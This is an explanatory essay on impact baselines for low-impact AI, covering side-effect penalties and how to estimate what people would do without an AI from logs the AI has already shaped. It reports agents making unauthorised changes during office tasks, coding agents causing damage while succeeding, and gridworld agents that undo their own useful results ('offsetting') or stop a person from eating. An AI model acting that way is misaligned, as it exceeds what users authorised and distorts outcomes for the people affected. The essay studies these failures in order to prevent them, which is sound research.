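# Estimating how people would act without an AI from data the AI has already shaped

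## What is an impact baseline?

An impact baseline is the world against which an impact penalty compares the actual world. A designer subtracts the penalty from an AI system's reward, and the penalty grows as the actual world departs from the baseline. The idea comes from research on low-impact AI, which tries to make a system safe without first writing down everything people value. The system should do its task and otherwise leave the world roughly as it would have been, but nobody observes that world. Where the system shares its surroundings with people, much of the baseline consists of what those people would have done, and once the system is running, most records of their behaviour already reflect its influence. An analyst who wants to know whether the baseline can still be recovered from such records will find most of the tools in statistics, econometrics and machine learning.

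### Why penalise side effects?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but no designer will think of everything in the room that the robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because they disrupt a status quo that may already reflect what people prefer.

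Current language-model agents have the same problem in office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 frontier models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs. In 12.8% of those successful runs, they also made a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. Much of that figure comes from ambiguous requests, where the safe course was to ask first. On unambiguous tasks, it was 4.1%. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless task but does damage along the way. Users may miss the damage because the task itself went well.

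A benchmark of this kind compares an agent's actions with a list of permitted changes, which whoever writes the task can draw up because the inbox is small. Another approach is written guidance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes guidance that models should minimise irreversible actions and keep their actions proportionate to the objective, while still weighing speed and effectiveness. Neither method measures an effect that spreads through the choices of thousands of people. For example, nobody can list in advance how many cars ought to use a given street. An impact penalty can quantify such an effect if someone supplies something to compare it with.

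### The penalty and its three standard baselines

In the general form that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, set out, the agent receives at each time t

r(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the world, r the task reward, bₜ the baseline state, d a measure of the distance between the two states, and λ a weight. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had earlier written U = u − μR, with the same structure. They put an upper bound on the task term u and none on the penalty R, so that no gain on the task could pay for an unlimited impact.

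The weight λ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the penalty fails to prevent side effects, and if it is too large, the agent does little or nothing. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent becomes useful, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a single reduction can take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Designers also have to choose a distance measure. One option, relative reachability, averages how much harder each possible state of the environment has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, so breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one.

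Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three choices of bₜ:

- The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began, so bₜ = s₀ throughout.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached by time t if the agent had done nothing since the start. "Nothing" here means a no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.
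- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then taken a no-op in place of its last action.

The choice of baseline can change what an agent does. In one example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The designer wants the agent to lift the vase and then stop. Under the starting-state baseline it does so, since the vase was whole at the start. Under the inaction baseline, the vase is broken in the comparison world, so the agent is penalized for as long as the real vase stays whole. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. In their experiments, it appeared consistently in five of the eight versions of the penalty that used the inaction baseline, and the stepwise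 baseline removed it in all eight. The stepwise baseline moves forward with the agent, so the agent is penalized for lifting the vase at most once, when it earns the reward.

The starting-state baseline causes problems when someone else acts. In another of their test environments, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. Eating the dish changes the starting state, and under two of the three distance measures the agent took the dish off the belt to prevent that. Amodei and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that an agent penalized for any distance from the starting state would resist changes made by other agents.

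The stepwise baseline also has a defect, since it can leave an agent with no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that opens the front door on its way to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The stepwise penalty penalizes the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends measuring inaction from the start of the episode instead. Lindner and colleagues were not satisfied with either baseline, since measuring from the start permits harmful offsetting and the stepwise version rules out useful offsetting.

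Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues hold that it should represent a safe policy, and they object that a no-op is unsafe for a car on a highway. Krakovna and colleagues take the baseline to represent what happens by default, good or bad, so a bad outcome that would have happened anyway is not a side effect of the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes the baseline in the side-effects literature as a reference point for measuring impact rather than a standard of good performance. The difference matters for estimation because a designer can stipulate a safe policy, but what would have happened by default is a matter of fact that the designer can get wrong.

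### From a simulator to a city

All these experiments took place in gridworlds, small simulated environments in which an agent moves from square to square. The inaction baseline is easy to find there because the designer can copy the starting state and run the simulator forward with a no-op at every step. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to do this and left other ways of computing the baseline to future work. The diner in the sushi environment adds no difficulty, because a rule in the program determines everything the diner does.

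No such program exists for real people. Naiff and Goel (2023) write in *Low-impact agency* that an AI needs, among other things, a prediction model, a default world and a measure of difference to judge its own impact. They add that the inaction baseline requires counterfactual reasoning, because the agent has already acted. When the default world depends on how thousands of people would have behaved, somebody has to estimate that behaviour from data.

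Suppose a company launches an AI route planner in a city with 100,000 drivers. Before the launch, 600 cars a day use a certain residential lane. Two years later every driver uses the planner, and 900 cars a day use the lane. Suppose also that if nobody had ever introduced the planner, traffic would still have grown somewhat, and the count would now be 700. The planner's true impact is then 200 cars a day. The analyst who has to calculate the penalty does not know the figure of 700, and has only the two counts, 600 and 900, and whatever the planner recorded while it was running.

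Let the distance d be the difference in daily cars. The starting-state baseline then gives an impact of 300 and charges the planner for 100 cars that it did not bring. The incentive is worse than the overcharge. A planner under this penalty can bring it down to zero only by keeping off the lane 100 cars that would have been there without it, which is the sushi problem again with drivers in place of the diner. The inaction baseline avoids this, but it depends on the number that nobody has counted. (Here "without the planner" means that the planner never existed; switching it off this morning, after two years in which drivers have changed their habits, might produce a different count.)

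### The same problem in causal notation

Statisticians have a compact vocabulary for questions of this kind. A potential outcome is the result that would follow from a given action, whether or not anyone takes it. Let A = 1 stand for a city with the planner and A = 0 for the same city without it, and let Y(a) be today's count on the lane in each case:

Y(1) = 900, Y(0) = 700, impact = Y(1) − Y(0) = 200.

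*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same notation to single decisions. Yₜ(a) is the outcome that would follow if the agent took action a at time t. An observer sees only Yₜ(Aₜ), where Aₜ is the action the agent took. For the lane, Y(0) can't be observed because there is only one city.

The do-operator distinguishes setting a variable to a value from observing it at that value. P(Y | do(A = 0)) is the distribution of the count if somebody kept the planner out of the city, whereas P(Y | A = 0) is its distribution in cases that happen to lack the planner. Suppose the planner's servers fail mainly during snowstorms. The lane may well be quiet on those days, but the snow alone could explain that, so the low counts would be a poor guide to an ordinary day without the planner. The do-operator and potential outcomes belong to overlapping frameworks, and *Parameterizing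 and Simulating from Causal Models* (2021) shows how to write the same quantity in either.

Armstrong and Levinstein used ordinary conditional probability to define their baseline as the world given that the AI never came on. To make this choice less risky, they proposed sending the signal that starts the AI through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it, so that a chance physical event decides whether the AI runs. If that event is unrelated to anything else that matters, observing that the AI is off gives the same distribution as setting it to off. Hardly any deployed product starts this way, because companies choose when and where to launch and people choose whether to sign up.

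Two further terms concern the data that a running system leaves behind. The logging policy is the rule by which the deployed AI chose its actions while it recorded the data:

π(a | x) = the probability of action a in situation x.

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, illustrate it with a streaming service that picks one item to recommend at the top of a user's home page. For the route planner, x might be a driver's origin, destination and departure time, and a might be the route offered. They assume that the result in one situation depends only on the action taken there. They warn that this assumption may fail on social platforms, where users affect one another. It also fails on roads, because each driver adds to the traffic that others meet.

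Overlap is the condition that every action under evaluation had some chance of occurring, in each relevant situation, while the system was recording:

π(a | x) > 0.

*Breaking Determinism* (2025) studies online advertising auctions with a fixed rule for picking the winner. A losing ad has no chance of appearing, so standard methods, which require every option to have some chance of being chosen, cannot use the logs to estimate how people would have responded to it. Similarly, if a planner answers every request, these methods cannot use its logs to estimate how people would act without its advice.

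Last comes identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the available data, together with stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. In symbols, there must be a single function f such that

P(y | do(a)) = f(P(v))

in every model that satisfies the assumptions, where P(v) is the distribution of everything the analyst observes. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives a definition of this kind in which a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, carries the assumptions. More data of the same sort cannot help when the condition fails, because the definition already grants the analyst the full distribution.

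*Parameterizing and Simulating from Causal Models* lists the usual sufficient conditions: consistency, positivity and conditional exchangeability. Consistency is the link between observed and potential outcomes given above, and positivity is another name for overlap. Conditional exchangeability means that, among cases with the same measured characteristics, the action a case received is independent of its potential outcomes. It would fail if the drivers who took up the planner first were also the most inclined to cut through side streets, and nobody had recorded that inclination.

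A quantity is not identifiable if two models can agree on all the data but give different values for it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) uses such a pair of models to prove non-identifiability for systems whose predictions alter the outcomes they predict. A rough version of this argument applies to the two counts on the lane, 600 cars before the launch and 900 today. These counts fit both a city where traffic would have grown to 700 without the planner and one where it would have stayed at 600, so they cannot distinguish an impact of 200 from one of 300.

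## Which world without the AI is meant?

The figure of 700 cars on the lane assumes that the planner never existed. The number could be different if the company switched the planner off this morning, and different again if a single driver deleted it while everyone else kept it. An estimand is the exact quantity an analyst sets out to estimate, chosen before the method. "Traffic without the planner" could mean any of several estimands, and a method that estimates one correctly can be badly wrong about another.

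### Who goes without the AI, and since when

Han, Bojinov and Basse (2021), in *Population Interference in Panel Experiments*, study experiments in which each person is either treated or untreated in each of several periods. In their most general setting, a person's outcome may depend on everyone's treatment in every period so far, so with n people and t periods each person has 2ⁿᵗ potential outcomes. For 100,000 drivers observed daily for two years, the exponent is 73 million, and an analyst sees only one of each driver's potential outcomes. Han and colleagues therefore assume that a short summary of all these treatments, called an exposure, determines the outcome. In one of their examples, the exposure consists of a person's own treatment in the current and previous periods and the fraction of their neighbours treated in each.

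For the lane, three variables are enough to describe who has the planner and when. Let Yᵢ(own, others, past) equal 1 if driver i uses the lane today and 0 if not. "Own" is 1 if the driver has the planner today, "others" is 1 if everybody else has it today, and "past" is 1 if everybody had it over the previous two years. The daily count is the sum of Yᵢ over all drivers.

| World | Each driver's outcome | Cars a day | Implied impact |
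|---|---|---|---|
| The actual world | Yᵢ(1, 1, 1) | 900 | |
| Never-deployed world | Yᵢ(0, 0, 0) | 700 | 200 |
| Switched-off world | Yᵢ(0, 0, 1) | 820 | 80 |
| One driver without it today | Yᵢ(0, 1, 1) | 500 (scaled up to the city) | 400 |

The figures of 820 and 500 are invented, like the rest of the example. Two years of advice have taught many drivers that the lane exists, so some would keep using it if the planner stopped this morning, which accounts for the 820. The 500 is for drivers who each delete the planner while everyone else keeps it. The planner spreads drivers over the side streets, which keeps the main road moving, so a driver who deletes it alone has little reason to turn off. If only 0.5% of drivers would take the lane in that position, that makes 500 cars in a city of 100,000 drivers. Many more would cut through if everyone lost the planner at once, because the main road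 would jam.

Suppose the company turns the planner off for one day without notice and counts the cars. The count is correct for the switched-off world but would overstate the number of cars in the never-deployed world by 120. If the company instead withholds the planner from a few randomly chosen drivers, it learns how the planner affects one driver among many users, but scaling that result up would understate the number in the never-deployed world by 200. Drivers who had never had the planner would also differ in their own past, which makes yet another estimand. Experiments are needed to measure how large such gaps are for real products.

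The gaps disappear under two assumptions that Han and colleagues describe as common in the analysis of experiments. A person's outcome must not depend on other people's treatment (no interference) or on past treatment (no carryover). If both assumptions hold, only the driver's own exposure today matters, and the three rows without the planner all reduce to Yᵢ(0). Neither assumption suits this case, because drivers share the road and remember past trips.

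Han and colleagues define the total effect as the average outcome when everyone is treated in every period, minus the average when nobody is ever treated. This definition makes sense whatever the pattern of interference. Estimating the total effect is much harder, because their method needs the relevant exposures to have a positive probability of occurring, which is the overlap condition again. If a separate coin toss decided each morning whether each of 100,000 drivers had the planner, the chance that nobody had it on a given day would be one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

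How people act without the AI can also depend on whether they knew in advance that it would be switched off. Han and colleagues assume that future treatments do not affect current outcomes, but they mention shoppers who delay buying because they expect a large discount. Similarly, drivers who heard a week ahead that the planner was closing might spend the week memorising its routes, so an announced switch-off could leave more cars on the lane than a sudden one.

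### What the inaction baselines compare

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues note that inaction can also mean an agent that is present from the start and always takes a no-op, as in their experiments. Lindner and colleagues point out that these baselines can differ because an agent's mere presence may influence its surroundings. In their example, if an AI takes over the wheel from a human on a highway and then does nothing, the car probably crashes, whereas without the AI the human would still be steering.

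Even an idle route planner would affect what people do. Drivers would install it, find a blank screen and complain, and the city might already have postponed a new road because of the launch. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested sealing the AI in a box so that people could not see whether it was active. Any visible impact would then come from its decisions rather than its existence. A product with 100,000 users cannot be hidden this way, so the initial inaction baseline matches the never-deployed world only if an idle product would have changed nothing that matters.

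The switched-off world is Naiff and Goel's future inaction baseline, in which the agent stops acting from now on. They class it as a causal question because it concerns a choice still to be made. This is a practical advantage, since a company can switch its planner off and see what people do. Using this baseline also avoids attempts to reverse changes made long ago, which Naiff and Goel warn could do serious harm because others may have made decisions based on those changes. For example, a café may have opened on the lane because of the new traffic, and a planner that tried to bring the count back down to 700 would take away its customers.

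For the planner, the stepwise inaction baseline leaves out only one action, a route offered to one driver. The comparison world keeps every recommendation made before 8:14 this morning but leaves the driver who asked at 8:14 without an answer, so traffic in the lane differs by about one car. The baseline still includes two years of altered habits. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues run both worlds forward with the agent inactive. This compares a planner that stops just after the 8:14 recommendation with one that stops just before it, and neither answers the next request.

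A little arithmetic connects this baseline with inaction from the start. Let Zₖ be the number of cars on some fixed later day if the planner acts as it did up to step k and then falls silent. Z₀ is the count if it never acts, and Z_K is the count if it acts at all K steps before that day. Then

Z_K − Z₀ = (Z₁ − Z₀) + (Z₂ − Z₁) + … + (Z_K − Z_K₋₁).

The left side is the impact measured from the start, and each bracket is the impact of a single action measured stepwise. A penalty that counts changes in both directions adds up the sizes of the brackets and ignores their signs. If one recommendation puts a car on the lane and the next takes it off again, the planner is penalized for two cars although the lane ends up as it was. Small stepwise penalties can therefore add up to much more than the overall impact. Conversely, a designer who looks at one bracket at a time may see only single-car changes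 while the lane gains 200 cars.

### Doing nothing, or doing something neutral

Preferences raise the same difficulty as traffic. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose reward function changes over time. The reward function describes how the person would currently rate the AI's actions, and θₜ is the person's cognitive state at time t, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect those ratings. Their term "natural reward evolution" refers to the distribution

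P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop),

where π_noop is the policy of taking a no-op at every step and H is the number of steps. A policy π influences the person's reward function if the distribution under π differs from this one.

Whether an AI influences anyone therefore depends on what the no-op is and when step 0 falls. If step 0 comes before a driver first uses the planner, the formula describes how that driver's tastes would have developed without advice. If step 0 comes two years later, θ₀ may already include a liking for side streets, and the formula describes what would happen if the planner were then switched off. The planner could then count as having no influence even if it created that liking, as long as the liking would now persist without it. Carroll and colleagues introduce the idea as what would happen in the system's absence, but in the formal definition the system is present and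 idle.

For some systems, it isn't clear what would count as doing nothing (the "no-op"). One of Carroll and colleagues' toy examples is a recommender that chooses between news and clickbait, where clickbait leaves users disillusioned. They treat showing news as the no-op because they expect that a recommender based on upvotes would show it by default, but they call this choice "somewhat arbitrary". If showing clickbait were the no-op, a recommender that always showed news would be influencing its users under their definition. They accept that the no-op is hard to pin down in practice but still find it useful for theory, and they conclude that designers should be more cautious about influence where the no-op is especially hard to specify.

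Research on social media has used several baselines. Carroll and colleagues list a feed in reverse chronological order, which may be the most common choice, as well as other recommenders, no platform at all, and random recommendations as a stand-in for no recommender. Without the platform, people would have free time to spend on something else, whereas a random feed would still take up their time. For the planner, the baseline could be no output, meaning a blank screen, or a neutral output, which might be the shortest route regardless of traffic. If many of the shortest routes ran down the lane, a planner that offered them to everybody might put 1,500 cars a day on it. Compared with that baseline, the real planner has removed 600 cars a day.

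A stand-in output can also shape what the AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having a human or a chatbot write a message whenever the AI stayed off, so that a coherent message would no longer prove the AI was on. They noted that the penalty would then push the AI to do nothing except imitate the human or chatbot perfectly, unless the designer exempted some desired result.

The same dependence appears in a definition of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, written ā. For action a in context x with outcome y, the harm is

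h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced, and U is the person's utility. The maximum with zero leaves out the cases in which the default would have been worse for the person.

In the simplest example from Richens and colleagues, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If the default is that she gives him nothing, she has done him no harm. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands over the clubs, and the harm is 1 on a scale where having the clubs is worth 1. Alice's action and Bob's outcome are the same in both cases. They treat the default as part of the question and give no general method for choosing it. They compare it to the control treatment in a medical trial, which the researcher also has to specify.

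Fixing the default still leaves a choice between measuring average effects and measuring harm to individuals. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give an 80% recovery rate. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, but under the second 10% of patients die who would otherwise have lived. An impact penalty based on the average number of cars also misses harm to individuals, because it doesn't measure whether some residents gained a quiet street while others lost one.

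### If a rival would have filled the gap

People tend to replace a missing AI. Armstrong and Levinstein remarked that if chance kept their AI off, people would probably try turning it on again. A commercial product may also have competitors. The figure of 700 is based on the assumption that no other planner would have appeared. Suppose instead that a rival company would have launched a similar one within months, and that the lane would now carry 880 cars. The planner's impact is then 20 cars if the world without it includes the rival's planner, and 200 if it doesn't.

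A supporter of the lower figure can argue that a baseline represents whatever would have happened by default, so the planner did not bring cars that would have come anyway. The baseline can include uncertainty about the rival because it can be a probability distribution, as it is in Naiff and Goel's formal treatment. With a 90% chance of a rival, the expected count is 0.9 × 880 + 0.1 × 700 = 862, and the expected impact is 38.

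One objection is that the planner could have been absent for many reasons. Its company might have gone bankrupt in the first week, which would have left the market open to the rival. The city might have banned all such apps, which would have kept the rival out as well. Both histories fit A = 0 but give different counts, so Y(0) has no single value until someone specifies why the planner is absent.

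Another objection to the default view concerns incentives. Suppose two planners each serve half the city, and either would take over the other's users if the other were absent. By the default view, each has almost no impact, although together they put 200 cars on the lane. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that a series of low-impact AIs might have a large joint impact, and they proposed making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, which they called a patch. They also showed how to make deliberate use of the difference between individual and joint impact. In their example, two AIs each compute one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid, and each considers only worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI counts as low-impact, but together they deflect the asteroid.

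Richens and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure as the rival planner's. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. The total harm is zero, since Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. But an analyst can also hold Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did, which was to steal nothing, and then Alice's theft harms Bob by the full value of the clubs. Doing the same for the lane means keeping the rival planner out of the comparison world, because it did in fact stay out, and the figure is 700 again.

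A causal model cannot determine which calculation to use. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who takes one dollar from Bob, preventing a more effective thief from taking two, with a person who shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The two stories have identical causal models, but intuitively the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not.

The never-deployed world is well defined once a designer has stated why the AI is absent and which other actors may respond. The designer of an impact penalty has good reason to exclude similar AI systems from that world, since otherwise a group of interchangeable systems could change a city while each received almost no penalty. But a planner may then be penalized for traffic that its absence would not have prevented. The choice also affects what an analyst has to find out. Estimating the 700 requires knowing how people drive when no planner is available,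 while estimating the 880 also requires predicting what another company would have built and how many drivers would have used it.

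## Why do logs made under the AI not reveal the baseline?

For every trip, the planner logs who asked for a route, when they asked, which route it offered and which streets the driver then took. Two years of these logs contain far more information than the two daily counts of 600 and 900, but they still do not determine how many cars would use the lane without the planner, because every entry describes a driver who had it.

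Two cities can have identical logs even if the planner adds cars to the lane in only one of them. In both cities, 900 drivers use the lane each day. In the first, 700 would take it without the planner, and the other 200 take it only because the planner offers it. In the second, all 900 would take it anyway. The planner therefore adds 200 cars a day in the first city and none in the second. The logs still match, because the same drivers ask for routes at the same times in both cities, receive the same offers and follow them. Another ten years of logs would match too, because the cities differ only in what drivers would do without the planner, and that situation never arises while it is running.

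Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) explain in *Actions Have Consequences* why it is misleading to compare drivers who were offered the lane with drivers who were offered the main road. A deployed system computes its output from the features of each case, so cases that receive different outputs also differ in their features. For example, drivers offered the lane may live near it. Even a fair comparison would only show how the effects of two pieces of advice differ, but estimating the baseline requires knowing what drivers do without advice.

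### Two models that no log can separate

Boeken and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. They study decision support systems, which give a prediction to someone who can act on it, such as a risk score that a doctor sees before choosing a treatment. This is a case of performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the outcomes it is about because people act on it. Their model has a switch, D, for whether the system is deployed:

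Ŷ = f(X, Θ)

Y = f₀(X, U) if D = 0

Y = f₁(X, Ŷ, U) if D = 1

X stands for the features of a case, Θ for the parameters of the prediction model, Ŷ for the prediction and Y for the outcome. U is everything unmeasured that affects the outcome, some of which may also affect X. In the lane example, X could describe a driver's trip, Ŷ could be the route that the planner predicts will be fastest, and Y could equal 1 if the driver takes the lane. When D = 0, the computer may still calculate Ŷ, but nobody sees it, so the outcome function does not include it.

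The deployment effect of a system with parameters θ is

τ(θ) = E[Y | do(D = 1, Θ = θ)] − E[Y | do(D = 0)].

Summed over all drivers, this is 900 − 700. The logs supply the 900, and the question is whether they also determine the 700, which is the baseline.

Two models that agree on all the data but disagree on the baseline would show that they do not. In the notation of Boeken and colleagues, s(M) is what an analyst can observe if model M is true, t(M) is the quantity the analyst wants, and t is identifiable from s if, for every two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy the assumptions,

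s(M₁) = s(M₂) implies t(M₁) = t(M₂).

Their Proposition 9 states that the distribution of features and outcomes under one setting of the system does not identify the expected outcome, given the features, under another. Records made with the system on are therefore not enough to determine what would happen with it off, or what a retrained version with different parameters would do.

The part of their proof that concerns the baseline needs only two short models. In both, X has a standard normal distribution, Ŷ = θX, and Y = X + Ŷ when the system is on. When it is off,

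Y = X + 1 in model M₁, and Y = X + 2 in model M₂.

With the system on, both models give Y = (1 + θ)X, so every distribution the analyst could observe is the same in both. With the system off, the average outcome is 1 in M₁ and 2 in M₂. The models differ only in f₀, the function that never operates while the system is deployed. Replacing 1 and 2 with any other numbers would also leave the logs unchanged. For the lane, the logs alone are compatible with every baseline from zero to 100,000 cars.

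Ruling out these models requires an assumption about how f₀ relates to f₁, and that assumption can't be derived from the logs. This holds even though a sceptic could fairly call the models contrived, since no real city has 100,000 drivers who would all swerve into one lane when a server goes down. Some assumptions are also too weak to determine f₀. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) supposes that the analyst knows the exact rule linking a medical risk score's accuracy to the average reduction in risk it brings about. The paper then constructs a different function for the risk without the score that satisfies the same rule and fits the same records. This is possible because the rule is a single equation about averages, which doesn't determine the risk of every kind of patient.

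The theorem covers a setting much simpler than a city. Cases are independent, the system does not change X, and nothing carries over from one period to the next, so the never-deployed and switched-off worlds are the same. The result still holds for roads, because letting drivers affect one another and remember past trips adds models to the class without removing M₁ or M₂.

The theorem leaves open the use of other data. If the analyst also has outcomes from people without the system, for example from a randomly chosen holdout group, the problem disappears. Boeken and colleagues get around the problem by measuring what they call a domain pivot, such as the treatment a doctor would choose before seeing the score.

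### An alarm that erases its own evidence

Their running example shows what happens when someone ignores the problem and trains on the logs anyway. Each patient has a feature X, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and without treatment the probability of a bad outcome is

σ(X − ½), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The risk rises with X and passes one half at X = ½. An alarm sounds for any patient whose predicted risk is above one half, and the treatment that follows eliminates the risk. The example has three periods, called epochs. The fourth column below shows the average outcome calculated from the formula as printed, and the last shows the figures that Boeken and colleagues report on a poster about the same work.

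| Epoch | Alarm | Who gets treatment | Average outcome from the formula | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Nobody | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Trained on epoch 1 | Everyone with X above ½ | 0.22 | 1/33 |
| 3 | Retrained on epoch 2 | Nobody | 0.50 | 1/2 |

In the second epoch the alarm works. Patients in the upper half get treatment and stay well, so bad outcomes occur only in the lower half. A model trained on those records therefore assigns no risk to patients in the upper half and, as before, a risk below 0.5 to everyone in the lower half. The retrained alarm never sounds, nobody gets treatment, and the average returns to where it started.

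The second-epoch figures disagree because the printed curve is too shallow to produce the reported one. Only patients with X below ½ contribute, so the average is

∫₀^½ σ(x − ½) dx = ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−½)) ≈ 0.693 − 0.474 = 0.219.

If the curve is σ(k(X − ½)), with a slope factor k, the average is close to (ln 2)/k when k is large. Setting this equal to 1/33 gives k ≈ 23, so the reported figures probably come from a much steeper curve than the one in the text. With this k, the deployment effect is −0.47, as Boeken and colleagues report, whereas the printed formula gives −0.28. The alarm fails in the third epoch with either curve.

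Boeken and colleagues call the distortion in the training data performative bias. For patients with a given X, it is their average outcome while the alarm is in use minus the average they would have with the alarm off. With the printed curve, patients at X = 0.9 have a risk of 0.60 without the alarm but zero in the second-epoch data, so the bias is −0.60. For patients with X below ½, the bias is zero. An analyst with only the second-epoch records could not tell which half of the patients had the distorted figures, because a group protected by treatment looks the same as a group that was never in danger.

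An alarm should show how high the risk would be if nobody acted on it, so its builder wants to remove the performative bias. The designer of an impact penalty wants to measure that bias. In the planner's logs, the bias is the 200 cars, once it is averaged over the drivers and scaled up to the city.

Nobody got treatment in the third epoch, so a model trained on its records recovers the true risks, and the alarm works again until the next retraining. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that this kind of alternation is not limited to systems with a single threshold. In their model, a higher score always prompts a stronger intervention. With repeated retraining, the scores converge if the response is mild enough, but tend towards a permanent oscillation between two values if it is strong enough.

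### Why it does not help if the predictions settle

Even if a model has stopped changing and its forecasts keep coming true, it may not describe how people would act without it, because the forecasts are checked against behaviour the model has already influenced.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supplied the standard terms for this situation. A distribution map, written 𝒟(θ), assigns to each possible model the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying it. (The script letter distinguishes it from the switch D.) Retraining means taking the data that the current model has produced and fitting the best model to them:

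θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] for Z drawn from 𝒟(θₜ),

where Z is a pair of features and outcome and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, so that it is the best fit to the data it has itself brought about. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to such a model if the loss function curves strongly enough and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model.

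Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give an example of how a stable prediction can conceal the untreated risk. A patient has a 50% risk of a bad outcome without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk. A stable prediction might then be about 30%, because doctors respond with moderate treatment, which lowers the risk to 30% and makes the prediction come true. But 30% is neither the patient's untreated risk nor the treated one, and it leads to milder treatment than a prediction of 50% would.

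They give only the end point, but a simple rule reproduces it. Suppose treatment reaches full strength at a predicted risk of 60% and is proportionally weaker below that. The first score, trained before anyone used it, is 50%. Doctors therefore treat at five-sixths strength, which cuts the risk to about 17%, and this becomes the next score. Weaker treatment then lets the risk rise to 39%, and later rounds give 24% and 34%, approaching 30%. If doctors instead give full treatment at 40%, the scores alternate between 10% and 40% indefinitely.

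A second patient might have a 30% risk with or without treatment. At the stable point, both patients' records show a prediction of 30%, a moderate treatment and a bad outcome in 30% of cases, but the first patient's untreated risk is 50% and the second's is 30%. As in the two-city problem, the records don't reveal the untreated risk, even when the model is stable.

Perdomo and colleagues show the same result with a formula for a coin toss. Each toss has a feature X that is either +1 or −1. A model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and its prediction changes the true probability to ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The only stable value of θ, at which the prediction matches the true probability, is μ/(1 − ε). This value is 0.25 both for a coin with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 and for one with μ = 0.25 and ε = 0, so both coins land heads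 75% of the time when X = 1. If the model instead gave every toss a 50% chance of heads, the first coin would land heads 70% of the time when X = 1, while the second would stay at 75%. Data collected at the stable value determine only the ratio μ/(1 − ε), so they cannot separate a coin's own bias from the influence of the prediction.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that such a model generates give no reason to doubt it. A model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the baseline. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, and adds that such predictions are often undesirable. In medicine, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues warn that a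 model whose predicted risks still match the observed frequencies after deployment may be useless for deciding whom to treat.

Traffic forecasts can also be wrong at first and later become accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a navigation system that recommends a small country road to people leaving a concert. So many drivers follow the advice that the road jams, which makes the forecast wrong. A better system would predict travel times that stay accurate after drivers respond to them. Such a system might correctly forecast 900 cars a day on a country lane. A designer who used its traffic model as the baseline for an impact penalty would calculate an impact of zero, because the forecast already includes the drivers' response to the system.

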